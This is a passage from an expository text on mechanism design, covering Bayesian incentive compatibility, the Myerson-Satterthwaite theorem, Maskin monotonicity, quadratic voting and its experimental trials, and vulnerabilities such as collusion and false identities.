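Under the pivot mechanism, honesty is the best policy whatever other people report, but the group has to give up some money to get that guarantee. Most institutions offer weaker guarantees. For example, keeping to one side of the road is sensible only if other drivers do the same. A mechanism could similarly produce good outcomes as long as people respond sensibly to one another. How much such a mechanism can achieve depends on what people know about each other.

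### Honesty on average

A rule is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if truth-telling is best on average for each person when everyone else is truthful. To work out that average, people need a shared estimate of how likely the others are to hold each possible set of preferences. In 1979 Arrow and, independently, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that under this weaker requirement, a group can choose the option with the highest total value and also balance its budget. Economists call their method the *expected externality mechanism*.

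Groves' formula pays each person the value that the others get from the decision. The new mechanism instead pays the value that the others can expect to get, given that person's report. Write e_i(v_i) for this expected total when person i reports v_i and the others are honest. In a group of n people, person i receives

r_i = e_i(v_i) − [1/(n − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} e_j(v_j).

Honesty is best for the same reason as under Groves' formula, though now only on average. The first term makes person i care about everyone's expected value, and person i cannot affect the second term. The budget balances because each person i receives e_i, and the other n − 1 people each pay an equal share of it.

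Erika's piano provides a two-person case. Suppose again that her valuation s and Peter's valuation b are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If Peter reports b, Erika keeps the piano whenever it is worth more than b to her, which gives her an expected value of (1 − b²)/2. If Erika reports s, Peter's expected value is (1 − s²)/2. Peter therefore pays Erika the difference,

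(b² − s²)/2.

When Peter raises his report slightly, his chance of getting the piano rises by the same amount, and his payment rises by that amount times his report. The extra chance is worth the extra payment only until his report reaches his true value, so he does best to report that value. Erika has the same reason to be honest. Whatever one of them pays, the other receives.

This depends on their having the right beliefs. If the piano was worth 0.2 to Peter, and he became convinced that it was worth less than 0.5 to Erika, with every value below that equally likely, his best report would be 0.4. Under the pivot mechanism, honesty is optimal whatever they believe about each other's values.

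The payments can also be hard to accept. If the piano is worth 0.8 to Peter and 0.6 to Erika, she has to sell it for 0.14. If it is worth 1 to her, she never sells it, yet she pays Peter a third of a unit on average. Peter could pay her a fixed sum to take part. But if the piano is worth nothing to him, he expects only a sixth from the mechanism and will not agree to pay more than that, so Erika would still be a sixth short.

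### When anyone may walk away

No other scheme closes that gap. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller with quasi-linear preferences and independent valuations, each of which can fall anywhere in a range that overlaps the other's. They proved that if each trader can refuse to take part after learning their own valuation, no Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism without an outside subsidy can produce a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more.

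The piano example shows why. If Peter's valuation rises slightly, he could keep reporting the old one and gain the increase whenever he got the piano. To keep him honest, the mechanism must let his expected gain grow at least as fast. Under efficient trade he gets the piano with probability b, so his expected gain must be at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over his possible valuations. By the same reasoning, Erika's expected gain must be at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need at least 1/3 on average, but efficient trade creates average gains of only 1/6, so someone else would have to supply the remaining 1/6.

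Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, under any bargaining rules, the two valuations must differ by at least 1/2 on average in the sales that take place. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average difference would be only 1/3. Dropping the sales with the smallest differences raises the average with the least loss of value, and the average reaches 1/2 when the traders drop every sale with a difference below 1/4. The piano then changes hands in 9/32 of all cases instead of half. Because the lost sales are the least valuable ones, Erika and Peter still capture 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

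Naming prices and splitting the difference, as Erika and Peter did earlier, achieves exactly this result. In equilibrium, Erika asks for two-thirds of her valuation plus 1/4, and Peter offers two-thirds of his valuation plus 1/12. No other procedure would do better on average, even though both of them exaggerate.

The theorem depends on its assumptions. If the seller's valuation is always 1 or 4 and the buyer's is always 0 or 3, they can trade efficiently at a fixed price of 2. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade can also occur when wealth affects what people will pay. The paper also lists several proofs that trade becomes almost efficient when there are many buyers and sellers.

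Larger numbers have the opposite effect on public decisions. Suppose a new drain is worth between 0 and 1 to each household in a street, with every value equally likely, and costs 0.25 per household. In a long street, the drain is almost certainly worth about twice its cost. But George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that if every household can veto the project, the chance of building it approaches zero as the street gets longer, whatever scheme of charges the residents use. One household's report hardly affects whether the drain is built, whereas a buyer in a market who understates their valuation risks not getting the goods. A household that would pay more for reporting a high value will therefore report a low one, so the street can collect little more per household than the lowest possible valuation, which here is zero.

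Large groups therefore have a practical reason to make people contribute to public projects, but if they do, they can't guarantee that nobody will end up worse off.

### What the designer would have to know

In *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, Nakamura (2026) asks how much a designer would have to know about people's preferences to escape impossibilities of this kind. The paper returns to strategy-proof mechanisms, applied to public decisions in which a group can keep the status quo. Green and Laffont showed in 1977 that no such mechanism can always pick the option with the highest total value, leave nobody worse off than under the status quo and avoid a subsidy.

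The designer needs information about only one number, the total gain from the best option. With two people, it is enough to know that this gain is either zero or between r/2 and r, for some known r. With n people, the nonzero range is from (n − 1)r/n to r. If the budget must balance exactly, the designer has to know the exact gain whenever it is above zero. Nakamura proved that allowing a wider set of possible gains in either case brings back the impossibility.

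Suppose two landowners can settle a boundary dispute in a way that is worth 8 more to them in total than continuing it. Under Groves' formula, each would end up with the full 8, so the mechanism has to charge each of them a fixed fee. A fee of 5 leaves each with a gain of 3, and the remaining 2 leaves the group. The same fee works for any total between 5 and 10, though the budget balances only at 10. If the total were 4, both would lose by settling. If it were 12, each would gain 7, which would require a subsidy of 2.

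An experienced mediator might well estimate what is at stake between two neighbours to within a factor of two. For a hundred people, the estimate would have to be accurate to within about 1%, and anyone who could estimate that accurately would have little need for the mechanism.

### When people know each other's preferences

Members of a small group often know one another's preferences well, even if the designer does not. They may then reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each person's action is best given what the others actually do. A designer with at least three people could ask each of them to report everyone's preferences, and ignore a single report that differed from the rest. Honesty would be an equilibrium because nobody could change the result alone, but for the same reason, it would also be an equilibrium for everyone to give the same false report. Maskin and Sjostrom's *Implementation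 Theory* (2002) therefore follows most of this literature in requiring every equilibrium to have a good outcome.

The energy authority that had to choose between oil and gas can meet this requirement if coal and nuclear power are also possible. Suppose that when Alice and Bob care mainly about the present, Alice ranks the fuels gas, oil, coal, nuclear and Bob ranks them nuclear, oil, coal, gas. When they care mainly about the future, she ranks them nuclear, gas, coal, oil and he ranks them oil, gas, coal, nuclear. The authority lets Alice choose a row and Bob a column:

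| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses top | Oil | Coal |
| Alice chooses bottom | Nuclear | Gas |

If they care about the present, oil is the only equilibrium. Alice could change it only to nuclear, which she likes least, and Bob only to coal, which he likes less than oil. In each of the other three boxes, one of them wants to change their choice. If they care about the future, gas is the only equilibrium for similar reasons. The authority gets the right fuel each time without asking either of them a question.

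This would be impossible if oil and gas were the only fuels, because Alice always prefers gas and Bob always prefers oil. Their rankings have to change in a way the mechanism can detect. Maskin found the exact form of this requirement, now called *Maskin monotonicity*. It requires that an option that counts as good in one profile still count as good after any change that does not lower it relative to any other option in anyone's ranking. This extends the monotonicity condition from the proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to rules that may accept several options.

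To see why it is necessary, suppose A is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. By changing only their own action, each person can reach only outcomes they like no better than A. If preferences change but A does not fall in anyone's ranking, those outcomes are still no better than A, so the same actions are still an equilibrium and still lead to A.

Many familiar rules fail this test, including plurality voting and the Borda count. In the primary example, Trump would have lost the plurality vote if Rubio's supporters had ranked Kasich first, even though this would not have lowered Trump on anyone's list. So no mechanism can have the plurality winners as its Nash equilibrium outcomes in every profile.

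Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, proved that, with at least three people, monotonicity is sufficient when combined with *no veto power*. No veto power requires a rule to accept any option that everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks first. In Maskin and Sjostrom's version of the proof, each person announces an option, a profile and a whole number between 1 and n.

1. If everyone announces the same profile and the same option, and the option is good in that profile, the group adopts it.
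2. If exactly one person dissents from such an agreement, the group adopts the dissenter's option, but only if the agreed profile implies that the dissenter likes it no better than the agreed one.
3. In all other cases, the sum of the numbers determines whose option the group adopts.

The second rule protects the group from a shared lie. Suppose everybody announces a false profile and an option A that is not good in the true one. By monotonicity, somebody must truly prefer another option to A even though they do not in the false profile. That person can ask for that option and get it. If people do not all agree, everyone except perhaps one person could trigger the third rule and choose a number that makes their own option win. They will refrain only if the outcome is already their favourite, and then the no-veto-power condition ensures that it is a good outcome.

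The game with numbers is odd, but Maskin and Sjostrom say that such mechanisms are meant to show which rules can be implemented, not to be realistic. *Nash implementation without no-veto power* (Benoît and Ok, 2008) shows that the second condition is unnecessary if the mechanism can use lotteries or awards, though it needs neither in equilibrium.

However, most of this freedom disappears if the group wants a single winner in every profile. Reny's proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem uses strategy-proofness only to establish monotonicity, which is Maskin's condition. So a rule that meets this condition and always names one winner is dictatorial if people may have any strict ranking and at least three options can win. With only two people, dictatorship is unavoidable even for rules that accept several options, unless they sometimes accept one that both people like less than another. Alice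 and Bob escape this result only because there are just two possible profiles in their case.

Larger groups can use rules that accept several options, but these may not narrow the choice much. For example, a mechanism can implement the rule that accepts an option unless there is another that everybody prefers to it. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, that rule accepts A, B and C.

### Taking turns and taking chances

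John Moore and Rafael Repullo avoided the monotonicity requirement by having people act in sequence. They assumed that people reach a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which everyone acts sensibly at every stage, including stages that play never reaches. This excludes equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out.

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, illustrate the idea with a buyer and a seller who both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer. A court cannot tell which. The aim is for the buyer to pay the true value. Maskin monotonicity fails here, because a sale at 10 does not become less attractive to anyone when the value rises to 14. The mechanism has three stages:

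1. The buyer announces the value. If the buyer says 14, they trade at 14.
2. If the buyer says 10, the seller may accept that price or challenge it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the fine as well as the price. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays a fine of 9 too, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

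Suppose the value is 14 and the buyer says 10. After a challenge, buying at 6 would give the buyer 8, while the coin toss is worth only 7, so the buyer accepts. The seller gets 15 instead of 10, so the seller has good reason to challenge. The buyer loses 1 overall, and would have broken even by telling the truth. If the value really is 10, buying at 6 gives the buyer only 4 and the coin toss is worth 5, so the buyer refuses. A seller who expects this will not challenge an honest buyer. In equilibrium, the buyer tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

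Moore and Repullo (1988) concluded in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* that almost any rule can be implemented in at most three stages if there is something like money to pay with, often even with only two people.

Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen, and separately Hitoshi Matsushima, avoided the restriction in a different way. They required the right outcome only with a probability close to 1, and let every other option win with a tiny probability. Suppose Ana ranks the options A, B, C and the group adopts A with probability 98% and B and C with 1% each. If she comes to prefer C to B, A is still at the top of her ranking, but she now ranks this lottery below one that gives C the whole 2%. Almost any change in preferences makes the chosen lottery fall in somebody's ranking, so Maskin's condition no longer restricts the rule. With three or more people, none of them indifferent among all the options,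 any rule that depends only on how people rank lotteries becomes possible in this approximate sense.

The drawback is that the group must sometimes carry out a result that everyone knows is bad. The members would then want to renegotiate, and if they expect to do so, the mechanism may stop working. Aghion and colleagues add that the method depends on people weighing small probabilities exactly as expected utility theory prescribes.

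Neither method removes the need to compare different people's satisfaction. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that a mechanism can respond only to changes in how people rank outcomes. If two situations differ in how much satisfaction each person gets but not in anyone's rankings, people will behave the same way in both. A group therefore cannot use these mechanisms to maximize total satisfaction, but it can maximize total money value, because what people would pay affects how they rank combinations of options and payments.

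### Doubt and retaliation

The three-stage mechanism requires the buyer and the seller to be certain about the value. Aghion and colleagues studied what happens if each instead has a private impression that is almost always right, and the buyer's is much more reliable than the seller's. If buyers were always honest, a seller who thought the value was 14 and heard the buyer say 10 would conclude that their own impression was wrong, and would not challenge. A buyer who foresaw this would say 10 when the value was 14, so honesty cannot be an equilibrium. Even if the buyer and the seller may randomize, no sequence of equilibria approaches honesty as the chance of error shrinks to zero.

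They also proved a more general result for mechanisms with finitely many strategies. If a sequential mechanism implements a rule that violates Maskin monotonicity, then arbitrarily small doubts of some kind will create an additional equilibrium with a bad outcome. Using sequential mechanisms to get around Maskin's condition therefore depends on an assumption about knowledge that real groups never quite meet. The proof does not show that people would end up in the bad equilibrium, or that every kind of doubt creates one.

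In experiments, the mechanism has problems even when both sides are certain of the good's value. In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) let sellers spend effort to make a good more valuable, and both sides then learned its value. The buyer announced a value, which set the price, and the seller could challenge it as in the example. In theory, buyers would tell the truth, so sellers would make a high effort.

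Buyers typically understated the value by a small amount, and sellers seldom challenged them. Sellers had good reason not to, because buyers rejected 80% of the counter-offers that followed a challenge, and each rejection left both sides with fines and no trade. When pairs could opt out of the mechanism, most did.

Rejecting the counter-offer after a small lie always cost the buyer money, so Fehr and colleagues concluded that buyers who did so were retaliating. Retaliation costs the buyer little. Suppose a good is worth 200, the buyer says 190 and the counter-offer is 195. By refusing, the buyer gives up only 5, while the seller misses out on the price and the buyer's fine and must also pay a fine. Two weeks before the experiment, the researchers had given participants a questionnaire about how readily they return unkindness. Buyers who scored high were significantly more likely to tell small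 lies.

Two changes to the incentives helped only a little. When Fehr and colleagues gave buyers a stronger reason to be honest, small lies became less common, but many buyers still rejected counter-offers, and only 35% of pairs kept the mechanism when they could opt out. When they reduced the fine, some buyers reported the lowest possible value and accepted the fine. Buyers with the lower fine told the truth 34.5% of the time and rejected 65% of counter-offers after small lies, and pairs kept the mechanism in 36% of cases.

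Other experiments had similar results. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, found that many buyers lied even when both sides knew the value exactly. *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information* reports an experiment in which lies increased significantly with only 1% uncertainty about the value, and some sellers challenged buyers who had told the truth.

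Later work was more encouraging. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, added the desire to retaliate to the theory and used it to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. As they explain in the *Online Appendix* (2021), the mechanism is designed to make sellers feel wronged in exactly the cases where they ought to challenge, so that retaliation helps to enforce honesty. But a designer who relies on this has to know how readily participants take offence, as well as what they might want.

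## The view that votes should have a price

Settling for honesty on average helps a group a great deal if it can use payments, but much less if it must decide a single yes-or-no question without them. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, explain why in a short lemma. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have dropped C and must choose between A and B. Each reports which option they prefer and how much they care, and a rule turns the reports into a probability of choosing A. If the rule is Bayesian incentive compatible, the average probability of A can depend on which side Ana takes but not on the strength she reports.

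To prove this, let A be worth v more to Ana than B, and let P(r) be the probability of A when she reports r, averaged over what the other two might report. Reporting r gives her an expected gain of v × P(r). Whenever v is positive, she wants P(r) to be as high as possible, so if reporting 100 gave A a better chance than reporting 1, she would report 100 even when v is 1. To keep her honest, the rule must make P(r) the same for all reports in favour of A, and likewise for all reports in favour of B.

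If nothing distinguishes the members in advance, the best such rule is an ordinary vote, perhaps with a threshold other than one-half. For example, if supporters of a reform gain 1 on average and opponents lose 2, the reform should need more than two-thirds of the votes.

Azrieli and colleagues found an exception for groups of three or more whose members differ in predictable ways. Suppose a reform is worth either 10 or −100 to Ana, the same to Ben, and either 1 or −1 to Chloe, with each possibility equally likely. The best rule that counts only yes and no votes and treats everyone alike requires unanimity, because a lone opponent would probably lose 100. Its average total gain is 21/8, or about 2.6. A better rule also adopts the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, which raises the average to 5. To remove any reason to lie, it also adopts the reform when the reports are 1, 1 and −100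 or when all three are −100, combinations that honest people would never produce.

This rule obeys the lemma. Ana raises the chance of reform from zero to one half by supporting it, however strongly, and the chance stays at one quarter whatever Chloe reports. The gain comes from giving more influence to the people who usually have more at stake, which requires the designer to know the probabilities in advance. A group that wants to respond to how much its members actually care must therefore make them give something up to express a strong opinion. It can charge them money, or it can decide several issues together, so that more influence on one issue means less on another.

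### A quadratic price

Under *quadratic voting*, people buy as many votes as they like, and n votes cost n squared, so two votes cost 4 and three cost 9. The economist Glen Weyl proposed the scheme for yes-or-no decisions in 2012, decades after Theodore Groves, Aanund Hylland and others had suggested quadratic charges for public goods. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, present it as a way to stop majorities from overriding minorities who care much more. They argue that the usual remedies, such as supermajority rules and rights that judges protect, cause gridlock or corruption.

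The square matters because of how people decide when to stop buying. Suppose everyone believes that each extra vote changes the chance of A by the same amount, p. Someone to whom A is worth u more than B expects v votes to bring them puv, and pays v². A little more voting brings in pu per vote and costs 2v per vote, so they stop when the two are equal:

v = pu/2.

Everyone's votes are then the same multiple of their value, and the side with the higher total value wins.

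In the running example, A is worth 3 more than B to Ana and 5 more to Chloe, while B is worth 10 more than A to Ben. A majority picks A, although B is better by 2 in total. If p is 0.2, Ana and Chloe buy 0.3 and 0.5 votes for A, and Ben buys 1 for B. B wins, and Ana pays 0.09, Chloe 0.25 and Ben 1. The group can split each person's payment equally between the other two, so it loses no money, unlike under the pivot mechanism.

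Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that only quadratic prices pick the better option for every possible list of values. If v votes cost v³, people would buy votes in proportion to the square root of their values. Ana and Chloe would together outvote Ben by about 3.97 to 3.16, and A would win even though B is better. If v votes cost v to the power 1.5, people would buy votes in proportion to the square of their values. B would win here, but it would also win by 49 to 34 if Ben's loss from A were only 7, which would make A the better option. As the price approaches a flat charge per vote, the person who cares most comes to decide alone, and as it gets steeper, everyone ends up buying one vote, which is majority rule.

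The argument depends on everyone sharing the same p, which is unrealistic among three people. If Ben knew that the other two would buy 0.8 votes between them, he would buy slightly more than 0.8 and save the rest of his money.

### What happens in a large electorate

With many voters, each person has little influence and little idea of how the others will vote, so a shared p is more plausible. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) examined whether a shared p follows from rational behaviour. They assumed that each voter's value is private and drawn independently from the same distribution, which has upper and lower limits and is known to all voters. They also assumed that a near-tie produces something between the two outcomes, as when the winners need some of the losers to form a working majority. Under these conditions, the expected loss of welfare approaches zero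 as the electorate grows, in every equilibrium where people with the same value buy the same number of votes.

The equilibrium is stranger than the simple argument suggests, because the winning side's expected lead stays about the same however many people vote. Suppose A's supporters value the result more in total than its opponents do, and no opponent would gain more than 100 from reversing it. An opponent who would gain 100 would pay for up to ten votes. If A's expected lead were well below ten, many opponents would find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to reverse the result alone. If it were far above ten, no vote could matter and nobody would buy any. The lead therefore settles near ten.

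In an electorate of a million, the average purchase is then about a hundred-thousandth of a vote. A voter whose value is extremely close to the limit would still buy enough votes to reverse the result, but the chance that the electorate contains such a voter is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of voters. The expected loss falls at about the same rate.

This theorem assumes that everyone votes and calculates extremely well. A hundred-thousandth of a vote costs a ten-billionth of a unit of money, and the expected benefit is just as small, so anyone who votes must have some other reason. Kaplow and Kominers (2024) object that the main papers on quadratic voting mostly assume full turnout and hyper-rational voters. They argue that the motives that bring people to the polls plausibly also affect how they vote. People who vote out of duty or to express an opinion need not buy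 votes in proportion to what they would gain.

*Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to three or more options. In its mechanism, people buy votes for or against each option, and the payments go to the other voters. The mechanism then draws the winner at random, with chances that rise steeply with net votes. If A, B and C had net totals of 2, 1 and 0, their chances would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. As the group grows, individual payments approach zero, vote totals grow without limit, and the best option becomes almost certain to win. Votes against an option are essential because without them the group can get stuck in an equilibrium with a worse outcome.

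The expected externality mechanism also balances the budget, but its designer has to know what people believe about one another. In the mechanism Eguia and colleagues study, only the voters need that knowledge. They still decline to recommend it for elections. It can fail in small groups, when preferences are correlated, or when voters collude, and it assumes quasi-linear preferences. They think it suits large groups of firms or shareholders better than citizens with unequal wealth.

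### Credits instead of money

One response to unequal wealth is to give every voter the same number of artificial credits. With a single issue, this gives the same result as majority rule. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each have 100 credits and nothing else to spend them on, each buys ten votes, and A wins by 20 to 10. The lemma implies that this is unavoidable, because voters give up nothing they want by claiming to care a lot.

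Credits become useful with a second issue. Suppose the three must also decide whether to let the public walk across their land. Ana would lose 4, Ben is indifferent and Chloe would gain 12. If a vote is equally likely to matter on both issues, each person gets the most from their credits by buying votes in proportion to their values. Ana, whose values are 3 and −4, buys 6 votes for A and 8 against public access, using 36 + 64 = 100 credits. In general, a person with 100 credits multiplies each value by ten and divides by the square root of the sum of their squared values to find how many votes to buy.

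| | Value of A over B | Votes for A | Value of public access | Votes for access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 6 | −4 | −8 |
| Ben | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 5 | 3.85 | 12 | 9.23 |
| Total | −2 | −0.15 | 8 | 1.23 |

B wins narrowly and the land opens to the public, so both decisions match the total values. Majority rule would have chosen A and produced a tie on access.

But the margin is narrow. If public access were worth 11 to Chloe instead of 12, she would move some credits back and cast 4.14 votes for A, and A would win even though nobody's opinion of A and B had changed. Credits measure how much an issue matters to a person compared with the other issues on the ballot, so the choice of issues affects the result.

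The outcome also depends on what voters believe. If Ana thought the vote on access was already decided, she would spend all her credits on A, which would win by 13.85 to 10. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez 2017) derives the general formula behind the table by assuming that every extra vote a person casts on an issue changes the chance of winning by the same amount. This assumption does not hold exactly in equilibrium, though Casella and Sanchez suggest that voters may not notice the difference. They knew of no analysis of how fully strategic voters would behave with credits and several issues. The large-electorate theorem covers single decisions that people pay for with money, so it does not apply here.

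### Bonus votes and linked decisions

Alessandra Casella had proposed a simpler scheme called *storable votes*. Voters get one regular vote on each issue and some bonus votes to use on any issues they like. In a large electorate, voters do best by putting all their bonus votes on the issue they care about most, so a single bonus vote is enough.

Casella and Andrew Gelman showed in 2008 that the bonus vote raises expected welfare under several assumptions about voters. In one version, voters are independent, nobody knows in advance which side is more popular, and supporters and opponents care equally on average. Let m be the average strength of feeling on an issue, and M the average strength on a person's strongest issue out of k. The gain over tossing a coin, as a multiple of the gain under majority rule, is then

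(km + M) / (km + m).

This is always above 1 because M is larger than m. With four issues and strengths equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it is 1.12, so the bonus vote adds 12% to what majority rule achieves.

Lalley and Weyl criticize storable votes because a voter gives up no more for a second vote on an issue than for the first, which encourages people to put everything on one issue. The regular votes limit this problem, since nobody can move them from one issue to another. The scheme is coarser, but it does not require much of voters. Ana and Chloe would both use their bonus votes on public access and Ben would use his on B, which would leave both issues tied. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that laboratory participants did not play the equilibrium strategies but did cast more votes when they cared more, which was enough to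 bring welfare very close to the theoretical prediction.

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved a more ambitious result in 2007. Suppose a group faces many similar decisions, and each person is known to care strongly about half of them on average. The group asks everyone to label half the decisions "strong" and the other half "weak". Anyone who exaggerates on one decision then has to understate another, so they might as well label honestly and use "strong" for the decisions they care about most.

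The quota forces some errors, because a person may care strongly about more or fewer than half of the decisions. On average, about one label in five is wrong with four decisions and about one in 25 with a hundred, so the group loses almost nothing when there are many decisions. Unlike storable votes and quadratic voting, this method works only if the designer knows how often people care strongly.

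### Buying votes from one another

People who want more influence could also buy votes directly from other voters. Suppose Ben offers Ana 5 for her vote. She loses 3 when B wins, so she comes out 2 ahead, and Ben gains 5 after paying her. Chloe loses 5, and the trade doesn't need her consent. Here the group ends up with the better option. But if Ben's loss from A were only 7, he and Ana could still both profit from the same trade, even though A would then be better for the group by 1.

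Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, analysed such a market in theory and tested it in the laboratory as a double auction, with public offers to buy and sell. In the equilibrium they describe, whenever votes are traded, one person ends up with a majority of them. A vote is valuable only for its chance of changing the result, so a buyer wants either enough votes to win or none. The market produces lower welfare than majority rule if the committee is large enough, or if the distribution of values is not very skewed.

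Casella and Turban, in *Democracy Undone*, studied the case where everyone knows how many people are on each side. Only the most determined person on each side tries to buy votes, and each tries to buy a majority. In a very large electorate the minority wins about half the time, whatever its size, so a proposal with 5% support would pass about as often as one with 45%.

Trading votes on one issue for votes on another involves no money, but it can still harm third parties. Casella and Sanchez describe work by Casella and Palfrey in which such trades can fail to reach an option that would beat every other in a majority vote. If the whole group cannot make a deal together, the trades can even lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another. A quadratic price avoids much of this trouble by making each additional vote cost more than the last, which makes buying a majority expensive.

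### Trials with voters

Surveys provide the most direct evidence on whether people use quadratic votes to show how much they care. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) surveyed American voters on ten policies, such as a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. About 1,000 people received 100 credits each to buy votes at a quadratic price. About 1,100 others rated the policies on an ordinary seven-point scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor", and a third group used both methods.

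| | Ordinary scale | Quadratic votes |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 68% | 65% |
| Average time spent voting | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of revisions | 1 | 5 |
| Average rating of the survey out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

In the group that used both, 13.1% took a strong position on at least eight of the ten policies on the ordinary scale, but only 7.2% did so with credits. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because 100 credits spread evenly over ten policies buy only three whole votes on each. A comparison among people whom the ordinary scale put in its top category for a policy is more informative. Those who bought four or more votes for the policy were more likely to ask how they could take action on it than those who bought three. But zero votes on a policy were less common than the researchers had expected, possibly because some people wanted to use up their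 last credits, so some small votes may not express an opinion.

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, in *Who cares?*, used a stricter test. They surveyed 3,551 Americans about ten policies and let them donate lottery winnings to groups for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could also write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage. Quadratic votes predicted the donations significantly better than an ordinary scale did. The advantage was less certain for the later tasks, because fewer people took part. Adding a question about each issue's personal importance to the ordinary scale produced no statistically clear improvement on any of the six measures. But 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1% for the others.

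Better measurement need not lead to better decisions. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias sent councillors in Brisbane summaries of residents' views from either a quadratic or an ordinary survey. The councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely, with slopes of 0.74 and 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match in size. With only 26 councillors, the pilot could have missed a modest difference.

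In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians online to test two voting rules on four proposals for that year's state ballot. The proposals concerned bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. Participants first voted normally and divided 100 points among the proposals by importance. Half then received a bonus vote. The other half used a simplified quadratic scheme, in which they could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2. To give the choices some consequence, the researchers promised that for each proposal that passed, they would give $250 to an organization that supported it.

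Both schemes gave the same four results as majority rule. The result on the immigration proposal came closest to changing, with the proposal failing by 124.6 to 124.4 under the quadratic scheme. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each group's answers. A minority won on at least one proposal in 30% of the quadratic samples and 35% of the bonus-vote samples.

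They then compared welfare on a scale where 0% is the result of tossing coins and 100% means that the side with more points always wins. On average, the quadratic scheme scored 98%, compared with 94% for majority rule in the same samples. The bonus vote scored 85%, compared with 71% for majority rule. These differences were not statistically significant. When the simulated voters used their votes as the real participants had, welfare fell in 36% of the quadratic samples with a minority victory and 28% of such bonus-vote samples.

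Some of those losses came from participants choosing heavy votes too often. The single vote of weight 2 was chosen by 40% of them, though in theory only 24% should have chosen it. The quadratic scheme did better when participants also had regular votes on every issue, which made it more like storable votes. The gains were small partly because majority rule already does well when both sides care roughly equally, so a scheme that measures intensity can help only on issues where one side cares more.

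Governments have tried quadratic voting mainly to set priorities. Eguia and colleagues mention that Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used credits in 2019 to help divide $40 million among proposals totaling $120 million. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* describes a smaller pilot in Harlem, where the leading proposal, for $1,000, received 136 votes. RadicalxChange, which organized the pilot, considers the method practical for local government. Both cases are evidence that officials can run such a vote, but neither includes a comparison with another voting rule, so they don't show whether it chooses better projects.

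### Collusion and false identities

Ana and Chloe can collude under quadratic voting, but it costs them more than under the pivot mechanism. Suppose they agree to buy votes as if each cared about both of their gains, which total 8. At the earlier value of p, each buys 0.8 votes for 0.64. Together they beat Ben by 1.6 to 1, and A wins. Under the pivot mechanism, they could make A win without paying anything, and neither had a reason to break the agreement. Under quadratic voting, Ana would save 0.55 by buying only the 0.3 votes she would buy for herself, so the agreement is harder to sustain.

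Voters who have credits can also gain by trading support. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) consider two voters who each want money for a different project in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*. With 100 credits, each can give their own project 10 votes. If both instead split their credits evenly between the projects, each project gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1 votes. The agreement multiplies each project's votes by √2 without either voter spending more credits.

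False identities are worse, because one person can use them without anyone else's cooperation. Someone who spreads 100 credits evenly over four accounts gets four times √25, or 20 votes, and with a hundred accounts they would get 100 votes. If people pay with money, someone with enough accounts can buy votes for almost nothing. Quadratic voting therefore needs a reliable way to check that each voter is a different person, which states have for elections but many online groups lack.

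Yu and colleagues studied Optimism, a blockchain organization that rewards software projects for work they have already done. Optimism selects its voters, which prevents them from splitting their votes among accounts but not from colluding. It used quadratic voting in its first round, the average of voters' proposed amounts in its second and versions of the median after that. The later rules have their own weaknesses if they ignore voters who give a project nothing. If 20 people give a project 100 each, five opponents can lower its average from 100 to 80 by giving it almost zero instead of zero. Counting every zero prevents voters from manipulating the average this way.

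### Quadratic funding

The largest experiments with quadratic formulas distribute money instead of choosing between options. Under *quadratic funding*, people donate to a project and a central fund adds a subsidy. If person i gives cᵢ, the project receives

F = (Σ √cᵢ)².

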